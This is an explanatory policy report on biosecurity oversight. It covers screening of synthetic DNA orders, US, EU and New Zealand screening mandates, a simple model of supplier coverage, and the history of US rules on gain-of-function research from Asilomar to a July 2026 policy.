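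The best evidence for the voluntary approach comes from a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, which found that compliance with the guidance was pervasive. But it also argued that suppliers would have a much stronger incentive to screen if federally funded scientists, who made up a very large share of American customers, could buy only from companies that did.

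The government took up that idea nine years later, in a 2024 framework that made screening a condition of federal funding. Researchers with federal money would have to buy from suppliers that declared they screened orders and customers, reported suspicious purchases, kept records and protected their data. The government had already revised its guidance in 2023 to cover RNA, shorter sequences, dangerous genes from organisms not on official lists, and the makers of benchtop synthesizers.

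Under the framework, a supplier attested to its own compliance by signing a statement, renewed it every year, and promised to tell customers within three days if it stopped complying. The Department of Homeland Security was supposed to develop ways of testing suppliers, but Epstein and colleagues found that the government never established a formal way to verify compliance. The rule would also have missed privately funded work, which accounts for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

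The funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues found that it had still not been replaced more than a year later, and a new federal policy came only in November 2026. In the meantime, some academics thought the 2023 guidance still applied, while others thought it had lapsed. The funding condition still had some influence abroad. IFP's writers spoke to a German supplier that had started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

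### Does the consortium cover 80% of the market?

Defenders and critics of voluntary screening often say that consortium members account for 80% of the market. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, concludes that about one in five orders probably goes unscreened. The 80% figure dates from the consortium's launch, when its five founders estimated that they represented about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

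The consortium covers a smaller share of companies than of the market because a few suppliers are very large. About 50 companies sold gene-length DNA in 2010. IFP now puts the number at roughly 200, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

Market share is a reasonable guide to how many ordinary orders are checked, but a weaker one to security, because a person refused by a large supplier can try any of the small ones. NTI's "one in five" is also a rough inference, because some companies outside the consortium screen and a member's check may fail. Nobody has published a reliable count of the suppliers that screen well. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes uptake around the world as uneven, with many suppliers in poorer countries under no explicit requirement to screen.

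IFP rejects the weakest-link argument that a single careless supplier makes everyone else's checks useless. Buyers who cannot tell which companies screen risk an investigation with every order, so some may give up. IFP compares this with hidden radio transmitters in American cars, which cut thefts sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. In the funder's own model of DNA orders, however, screening achieves little until more than half of suppliers do it, and its effectiveness rises quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. IFP's target is 80% of companies, which is much more demanding than 80% of the market.

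The comparison with cars also depends on secrecy. Under the 2024 framework, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a list of suppliers that said they complied, so that scientists could see where to order. IFP warns that such lists also show buyers who want to evade screening which companies to avoid. A voluntary scheme struggles to avoid this problem because public recognition is one of the few rewards it can offer.

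### The 2023 test and the argument over it

In late 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders with 38 suppliers for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Esvelt, the biologist who led the team, told a Senate committee that everything the researchers and the companies did was legal (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024).

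The consortium called the study misleading. It said that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. The first objection matters because suppliers are supposed to serve reputable scientists, and a real attacker might not have such a connection. But Esvelt gave the senators a very different account of what the suppliers could have known about the customer. The second objection is a better defense of the companies than of the screening system, because if a dozen members followed the protocol correctly and still shipped the DNA, the protocol was too weak.

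Other tests reportedly had similar results. IFP's writers took part in one and reviewed evidence from two more, conducted in 2023 and 2024, and say these confirm that screening across the industry is inadequate against a determined buyer. The organisers have not published the results, partly to avoid exposing specific weaknesses. This is sensible, but it means outsiders have to trust a summary by people whose employer funds work on better screening.

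Part of the difficulty is that companies have had no good way of knowing how well they screen. Kane and Parker, who interviewed 18 suppliers at around the time of the MIT test, found that suppliers treated every purchase as potentially dangerous until their checks had cleared it. The sensitivity of those checks varied between companies, which Kane and Parker attributed to a lack of standardised oversight. EBRC reported in January 2025 that suppliers could not measure how well their systems performed. The consortium does give prospective members a set of test sequences. But Diggans and Leproust, who worked for the member company Twist Bioscience, admitted in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) that it was hard to say when a screening system was "good enough", and recommended regular tests by skilled outsiders.

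Voluntary cooperation has worked better at repairing a weakness once someone has found it. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft, two DNA suppliers and several screening specialists showed that AI-designed proteins could evade some screening tools. The team also helped develop an update, and the updated software missed only 3% of the malicious sequences in a second trial. The update helps only at companies that install it, so it has no effect on suppliers that do not screen.

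### What the checks cost

Checking sequences is now cheap. Free software is available, and IFP argues that no supplier in 2026 can credibly claim that sequence checks are too expensive. Checking customers costs about ten times as much per order. Acelas, in *AI to screen DNA orders*, cites a 2015 estimate that companies spend 87% of their screening time following up flagged orders with customers.

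Acelas and colleagues later tested whether AI could do some of this work (*AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders*, 2026). They gave five language models and human screeners the same task of verifying 41 customer profiles, each paired with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. A human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, or about 16 minutes of work at the assumed wage of $54 an hour. When AI gathered the information and a person reviewed its report, the cost fell to $1.18. The best model passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for the humans.

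IFP says a typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210. The human check would add roughly 7% to 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. Only customers with flagged orders need the full check, so the average added cost is smaller. But companies told Acelas that a real flagged order could take trained staff several hours. Three hours at $54 would cost $162, which is more than many orders are worth. The experiment probably leaves out much of the slow correspondence that makes difficult cases expensive, and AI may save less on that work. The models also missed more warning signs for Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China often use personal email addresses.

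Even a small screening cost matters to a company that gets little in return. Diggans and Leproust observed that the price of DNA keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, so screening takes up a growing share of the price. They wrote that companies with thin margins or few orders had strong economic reasons not to screen. Liability does little to change this, since investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to a supplier that kept no records. These incentives create the two-firm problem described in the previous section.

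### Why suppliers ask for regulation

Suppliers have drawn the same conclusion. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system". He says that a company that skips screening may win an order that a careful company delays or refuses, and he wants one federal standard with audits and penalties. He also signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory, and Esvelt told the Senate that the consortium itself had asked for regulation. Bills now before Congress would grant much of this request.

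The larger suppliers have a commercial interest in a law requiring screening. They already pay for screening, so the law would add little to their costs and more to those of competitors that do not screen. That is a reason to look closely at who writes the standard, but their complaint could still be valid. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also argues that a uniform requirement would let suppliers compete on equal terms and probably make screening more cost-effective.

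Suppliers also want the government to make decisions that they are badly placed to make themselves. They have asked for nearly two decades which sequences to flag, and IFP says no government has yet given a sufficiently detailed answer. A supplier loses legitimate customers to less cautious rivals if it flags too much, but may help a dangerous buyer if it flags too little. Esvelt said customer checks have a similar gap, because companies do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

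## What would a legal duty to screen DNA orders add?

The White House met part of the suppliers' request on 5 November 2026 by issuing a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). The policy replaced the 2024 framework and came fifteen months after the president's deadline. A supplier can no longer qualify just by signing a statement that it screens, because a federal agency will test whether the screening works. But NSTM-6 is still a funding condition, so it applies only to people who spend federal research money. Extending the duty to everyone else would take an act of Congress.

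### What the federal policy requires

NSTM-6 takes full effect in October 2027. From then on, anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research, directly or through another grantee, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier must check every order of 50 nucleotides (letters of genetic code) or more with a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

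The government had already planned the 50-nucleotide limit. The 2024 framework set the limit at 200 nucleotides at first and was due to lower it to 50 on 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The stricter limit will therefore apply to federal grantees about a year later than originally planned.

The bigger change is that NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the official list of sequences of concern that suppliers have asked for, and try to get test orders past both the software and the suppliers. For the list, NIST can draw on the work of the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, software developers and scientists, which IFP says has already categorised more than 1.1 million sequences.

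Until now, the supplier decided whether to report a flagged order to the FBI. Under NSTM-6, the verified screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. An official could then, in principle, notice one buyer trying several companies, which no single supplier can see.

The penalties fall mainly on buyers. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Compliance also affects federal payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories order. A supplier without a certificate loses its federally funded customers but faces no general ban on selling DNA.

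The policy leaves privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals free to buy from anyone, as the 2024 framework did. These include the buyers who worry people most. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, which paid for its own laboratory, would have no grant to lose. The policy says officials should apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative found no mechanism for doing so. Suppliers with both grant-funded and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

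NSTM-6 could also be short-lived. A future president can revise it without Congress, as happened to the 2024 framework, and NIST's duties depend on available funding.

### The bills in Congress

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would turn the funding condition into a general legal duty. U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. It would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes, distributes or resells synthesis machines there. It would apply regardless of the customer's source of funding or the supplier's home country.

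The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would then have to review them at least every two years. Auditors would examine how suppliers had handled orders and customers, and would test the suppliers at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The attorney general could also sue an individual for up to $500,000 or a company for up to $750,000. A customer check done by a person cost $14.04 in the study by Acelas and colleagues, so $750,000 would pay for about 53,000 checks. A penalty that large should make a small supplier comply if it expects to get caught.

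The bill includes provisions meant to limit the burden on ordinary research. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with good records, and could skip the customer check for products that are clearly harmless. They could also ask the government for help with ambiguous results.

As introduced, however, S. 3741 does not explicitly require suppliers to keep records or report suspicious customers to the police, though the Commerce Department might add these duties in its regulations. NSTM-6 is clearer on both duties. The bill does provide for a central mechanism to receive information about worrying orders and look for patterns across suppliers. It covers only sales to people in the United States, so an American company could still ship unscreened DNA abroad. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the final law to cover foreign sales as well.

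The House of Representatives has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* mentions a House bill from August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, which is narrower than the Senate's and may be H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks that H.R. 10197 and the Senate bill both have strengths. It wants their sponsors to merge them and a law to pass early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed before that Congress begins will lapse, so the sponsors would have to start again.

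A legal duty to screen DNA orders has prominent supporters. On 3 June 2026, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping. Signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and David Baker, a 2024 Nobel laureate in chemistry. The signatories urged Congress to act in the current session and called the support "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds", according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

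ChinaTalk notes that the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers, so the AI executives who signed the letter were supporting a law that would require very little of their own companies. The leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, as one of the letter's organisers reports in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their signatures are stronger evidence because their companies would have to do the screening, even though the larger firms would gain an advantage over rivals that don't screen.

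Mehta and Hopkins are cautious about the bills' chances. They write that Congress has been passing fewer laws than ever, and that partisan fights and disputes over jurisdiction can stop even a bipartisan bill. Some states have tried to act first. In California, Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced Assembly Bill 1864 on 11 February 2026. Gammack praised the state's effort and wrote that the bill seeks to impose duties within California similar to those in the Senate bill. It was still a proposal when he wrote. New York legislators also have a screening bill.

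### Proposals in Europe and New Zealand

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. For companies with revenue above $15 million, that maximum is higher than the $750,000 maximum in S. 3741. According to Zakaria and colleagues, the proposal would also require suppliers to report suspicious transactions and manufacturers of benchtop machines to build screening into them.

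New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would have a regulator approve suppliers and would make non-compliance an offence, but it has stalled in a dispute over its rules on genetically modified organisms. Putting screening into a larger package carries this risk, and the European proposal is also part of one. Britain's detailed guidance is voluntary, although IFP says the government made compulsory screening a priority in 2025.

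| Measure | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6, United States | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion | Issued; full effect in October 2027 |
| S. 3741, United States | Anyone selling synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to US buyers | $750,000 for a company | Not passed |
| Biotech Act, European Union | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | 5% of annual worldwide revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
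| Gene Technology Bill, New Zealand | Suppliers and makers of benchtop machines | Set by the new offences | Stalled |
| Screening guidance, United Kingdom | Nobody | None | Published in October 2024 |

### How many suppliers have to screen?

Sentinel Bio's staff tried to answer this question in 2025 with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande. According to IFP, their model is a Markov chain, which follows a determined buyer through a series of steps, each with its own probability. Fear of being caught may deter the buyer, or a police investigation may stop them, before they place an order. Otherwise, the buyer can get the DNA by identifying a supplier that does not screen, choosing a supplier at random, or choosing one whose screening fails. A supplier that catches the attempt may report it. A buyer who fails but is still free and willing can try again.

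In one model, screening achieves little until coverage passes 50% to 60%. The main argument for a legal duty is that two decades of voluntary effort have not raised coverage to that level, and a smaller gain, such as going from 10% to 20%, barely helps.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a share *c* of suppliers screen, and their screening catches a share *e* of dangerous orders. A buyer who picks a supplier at random is then caught with probability *ce* and gets the DNA with probability 1 − *ce*. Each time the buyer is caught, there is a probability *r* that this ends the attempt for good, for example because the police make an arrest. Otherwise the buyer starts again with the same chances as before. If *P* is the chance of eventual success, then

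*P* = (1 − *ce*) + *ce*(1 − *r*)*P*

The first term is success on this order, and the second is being caught, staying free and succeeding later. Solving for *P* gives

*P* = (1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*(1 − *r*))

The table assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance of success if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 95% | 92% |
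| 30% | 100% | 84% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 11% |

A persistent buyer who faces no consequences for being caught will eventually succeed unless every supplier screens perfectly. Refusing an order without reporting it only delays the buyer, so it matters a great deal that S. 3741 includes no reporting or record-keeping duties.

Each increase in coverage also helps more than the last. With *r* at 0.5, going from 10% to 20% cuts the buyer's chance by about 5 percentage points, while going from 80% to 90% cuts it by about 12. But the simplified version has no sudden change at 50% or 60%. The sharper bend in Sentinel Bio's results must come from its extra steps and the probabilities it chose, which outsiders have to request. The finding that low coverage achieves little is therefore more certain than the exact threshold. IFP similarly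 writes of its own 80% target that 75% would already be far better than 30%.

Wide coverage helps little if the screening is poor. If screening catches only half of dangerous orders, 80% coverage leaves the buyer with a 75% chance instead of 44%. If it catches one in 13, the disputed result for consortium members in the 2023 MIT test, the buyer's chance would be 96% even if every supplier worldwide screened. NIST's tests may therefore matter more than NSTM-6's formal requirements. Mehta and Hopkins similarly warn that without reliable ways to measure screening tools, a mandate could produce paperwork but little security.

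The simplified model leaves out two important factors, deterrence and buyers' knowledge of which suppliers do not screen. If fear of an investigation stops half of would-be buyers from ordering, the average chance of success falls from 44% to 22%. If instead half of buyers know which suppliers do not screen, those buyers always succeed, and the average rises from 44% to 72%.

IFP thinks a national law helps with both, because a buyer has to assume that any supplier in the country may screen, even if some break the law. This seems right within a country, but buyers can also see which other countries have no such law. Under NSTM-6, researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, so the policy may recreate the problem with the old public lists of compliant companies. Obtaining DNA is only one step towards a weapon, so none of these percentages is the chance of an attack.

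### Is compulsory screening worth its cost?

In Britain, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and RAND Europe estimated that every £1 spent on compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits, IFP reports. Supporters quote this figure more often than any other. The benefits are the economic damage, deaths and illness that screening would avoid by preventing pandemics. The net gain would average £150 million a year over 20 years. Together, these figures imply that screening would cost about £60 million a year and bring about £210 million in benefits.

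The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is, how much damage it would do, and how much of the risk British screening would remove. Suppose, for illustration, that such a pandemic would cost Britain £1 trillion. Screening would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of one by 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000. The biosecurity specialists in the 2025 survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, so reducing that chance by one-fiftieth would be enough. But many epidemics of that size would do much less than £1 trillion of damage to Britain, and screening would have to prevent more than one in fifty of those to pay for itself.

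The third question is the hardest for a country acting alone, because a pandemic can start anywhere and a buyer refused in Britain can order from abroad. The estimate also can't be tested against past cases, since nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. AEI expects broadly similar results for the United States. That is plausible, and the larger American market should give a US law more influence over foreign suppliers, but the prediction is based on the British work. The estimate is best read as showing that screening is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it prevents a catastrophe only very rarely.

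### What a mandate would still miss

American and European laws would not by themselves get most of the world's suppliers to screen. About 36% of companies that sell gene-length DNA are in the United States and the EU. If all of them screened and nobody else did, a buyer would have an 81% chance of success in the simplified model, with *e* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.5. If Chinese companies also screened, 69% of companies would be covered and the buyer's chance would fall to 55%. China has no national screening policy, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the industry consortium.

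These figures are too pessimistic if American rules influence companies abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. They think an American requirement could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign companies that want those customers would have to screen. But covering half of orders does not mean that half of suppliers would screen. A small company that never sells to the United States would have no reason to start screening, and a buyer trying to avoid checks might look for one.

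Many DNA suppliers may not screen their orders. Zakaria and colleagues cite a worldwide map from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation that promotes screening. Of more than 700 known suppliers, only 69 had screening that outsiders could identify. Others may screen without advertising it, so the true share is probably higher than 10%. But researchers the organisation interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. Zakaria and colleagues attribute the lack of screening more to missing rules and high costs than to opposition, and recommend starting with simple checks that poorer suppliers can afford. A very demanding standard could make those suppliers give up altogether.

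Short fragments are another gap because they contain less information than whole genes, which makes it harder for software to tell whether they are dangerous or what the customer wants them for. According to IFP, some tools can now screen pieces of only 30 nucleotides, which is below the limit in NSTM-6, with few false alarms. Spotting a suspicious pattern across several companies also requires them to share information about their customers' orders, and efforts to build a clearing house for this have only begun. The problem has become more urgent in the past year. Monrad and colleagues (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from Sentinel Bio, that advances in joining short pieces mean that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. AI tools can also design sequences that differ from any known threat, so screening software will increasingly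 have to predict what a sequence does as well as check what it resembles.

With a benchtop synthesizer, the check has to happen in the machine. NSTM-6 requires machines bought with federal money to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, but allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines but did not require this control. S. 3741 would extend screening duties to the machines' makers and resellers, whoever the customer is.

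Benchtop machines are likely to become more common and to make longer DNA. IFP argues that building controls into new models now will be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines already in use. Sentinel Bio considers secure benchtop machines essential to its plan for 2030. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody in the world was working full-time on securing these machines.

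## Who decides whether a dangerous experiment may go ahead?

Synthesis screening targets buyers who have no good reason to own dangerous DNA. It doesn't stop a qualified scientist in a well-run laboratory from making a pathogen more dangerous to study it. This is a form of gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Most such research is harmless. In the United States, the funder has usually decided whether the knowledge from the few dangerous experiments is worth the risk.

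### Asilomar and the first guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. The letter had no legal force, but there is no record of anyone defying it.

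About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments still should not be done. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976.

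The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research bound only institutions that took NIH money. Congress considered several bills to extend them to everyone but passed none. In 1977, after a public argument over a new laboratory at Harvard, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance extending them to all such research within the city. From 1978, Britain required laboratories to notify its safety regulator of genetic engineering work, whoever paid for it.

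Supporters of self-regulation point out that the scientists saw a possible danger before it hurt anyone and stopped work that mattered to their careers. The scientists also wrote rules that NIH could relax once the risks turned out to be smaller than feared, which is harder with a statute. Critics reply that the scientists were judging their own work, that they wanted to head off legislation, and that hardly anyone at the meeting represented the public.

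The Asilomar organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, along with the ethics of altering human genes. Using weakened bacteria protects against a leak, but it doesn't stop somebody who wants a dangerous strain. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was expanding its secret biological weapons programme at the time. These gaps don't make the safety rules wrong, but Asilomar shows only that a small group of mostly publicly funded scientists, with few products to sell yet, could agree on how to avoid accidents.

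The guidelines still apply but may soon be replaced. They cover only recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory that grows an unaltered natural pathogen can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) introduced a draft replacement on 19 August that would cover all biohazards and reduce bureaucracy for low-risk work. According to a comparison published by NIH (2026), institutions would have to make a written promise of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years. The new policy would still be a condition of NIH funding.

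### The bird flu papers

Deliberate misuse got serious attention only after the anthrax letters of 2001. That year, Australian researchers also reported that they had unintentionally made a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. A committee of the US National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, responded with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. It proposed that local biosafety committees review such experiments first and refer hard cases to NIH.

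The government set up the national advisory board that the report recommended, but did not require these experiments to be reviewed in advance. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky pathogen research, calls the report "excellent yet neglected" in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

By 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, had separately produced bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. The two scientists said their work showed that bird flu could start a pandemic and identified mutations for health officials to look for in the wild. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought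 these benefits too small to justify creating a virus that could cause a pandemic if it escaped.

In December 2011 the advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments, but it had no power to insist. In January 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such work, which they later extended to about a year. After reading revised versions of the papers, the board dropped its request, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government had the clearest legal power to stop one of the papers. It made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his abroad, and then granted it.

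The viruses already existed by the time anyone outside the laboratories had this debate. In response, the government told its agencies in March 2012 to review research on 15 listed pathogens and toxins if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy gave universities a similar duty.

### The pause and what followed it

In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work, with or without federal money, to pause voluntarily.

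At NIH, the agency's own staff decided which projects the pause covered. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how a committee of NIH scientists handled a proposal in 2016 for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to the group, members discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions and allowed it to proceed. The group has a strong view of the subject, but its account fits the more general weakness that an agency that wants to fund good science was also deciding whether its own projects were too dangerous.

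The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review proposals for research that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The panel reviewed only the projects that the funding agency sent it, a handful in its first five years. It did not publish its members' names or its reasoning.

A 2024 policy merged the earlier rules and covered many more pathogens. Institutions would review a broad first category of research, and a department-level panel would also review a second category with pandemic potential. The policy also barred federal funding for either category in seven countries, including China and Russia (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*).

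| Measure | Who reviewed the work | Who could say no | Whom it did not bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | A local committee, and NIH for the riskiest work | The institution or NIH | Laboratories without NIH money |
| Advisory board proposed by the Fink report | Outside experts | Nobody, as it only gave advice | Everyone |
| Policies of 2012 and 2014 | Funding agencies and institutions | The funding agency | Anyone working on unlisted pathogens, or without federal money |
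| Pause, 2014–17 | Agency staff | The funding agency | Privately funded scientists, who could choose to join |
| Panel of 2017 | Officials from several agencies | The funding agency, after hearing the panel | Privately funded laboratories |
| Policy of 2024 | The institution, plus a department panel for the riskiest work | The funding agency | Institutions without federal money |

### What the select agent law adds

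Refusing a grant does not make an experiment illegal. US law is much stricter about who may possess the most dangerous pathogens. In 1995 an American with links to white supremacists obtained plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection, and prosecutors had to charge him with fraud because owning the bacteria was not a crime. Congress regulated transfers of such pathogens the following year. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, it extended the rules to possession and use.

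A laboratory must now register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture before holding a select agent. It must keep an inventory, have security and safety plans, and report every theft, loss or release. The FBI checks each person who will have access against criminal, immigration and other records. For the most dangerous agents, employers must also judge whether staff are suitable and keep monitoring them. That duty dates from 2012, after the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with authorised access.

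Inspectors visit before registration and at intervals afterwards, sometimes without notice. They can suspend a laboratory's work. The 2002 law set civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution, and these limits rise with inflation. Unregistered possession can bring up to five years in prison. These rules apply to private companies as well as universities.

The law mainly controls who holds a pathogen, not what they do with it. A registered scientist needs advance permission for only a few kinds of experiment, such as some that make a select agent resistant to drugs. The law also covers only listed pathogens, so it does not apply to a newly discovered virus until officials add that virus to the list.

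Accidents have continued under the programme. Between 2004 and 2010 laboratories sent the CDC 727 reports of thefts, losses or releases. Eleven involved laboratory infections, none of which killed anyone or spread further. Texas A&M University failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis in 2006. The CDC suspended the university's select agent research in 2007, and Texas A&M paid a $1 million fine.

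Some of the worst failures happened in the government's own laboratories. In June 2014 CDC staff failed to kill a batch of anthrax bacteria before passing it on, potentially exposing dozens of colleagues. Weeks later, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In 2015 the army discovered that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that staff believed was dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received some, either directly from Dugway or through other laboratories. None of these failures caused a known infection.

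The record is weaker evidence of the programme's effect than it seems. Laboratories outside the programme may have as many accidents or more, but they have no comparable duty to report them all, so nobody can make a fair comparison. Registration clearly did not prevent careless handling, even at the agency that runs the programme, but it did give inspectors the power to act afterwards. In 2019 the CDC halted select agent research at Fort Detrick, the army's main biodefence laboratory, partly because of problems with treating its wastewater.

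### The policy of July 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. A day earlier, President Trump signed the order that also suspended the DNA screening framework. The order required officials to replace the research policy within 120 days and stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The replacement arrived more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 but does not change the select agent rules. The older policies mostly started from lists of pathogens, whereas this one covers any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment, and its restrictions depend on what an experiment could do to the agent.

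The policy names seven outcomes. They include making an agent more harmful or contagious, changing which hosts it infects, helping it resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. Most resemble the Fink report's categories, as Wain-Hobson notes, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions:

- It seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so.
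- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in patients that overwhelms hospitals.

Research that "could potentially" produce such an outcome can still get federal money after review. The lead scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, the proposal then goes to a single government-wide review body, which has about 90 days to advise whether it falls into the category barred from federal funding. Reviews can be faster in emergencies and for national security projects.

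The policy's "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, and officials sit on it alongside outside experts, although members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It advises the agency, and the text doesn't make clear whether the agency may ignore a negative recommendation. Still, having one body review every referred case is better than having each agency judge its own. The body can also randomly audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered, so a false statement has at least a 75% chance of escaping the audit in a given year.

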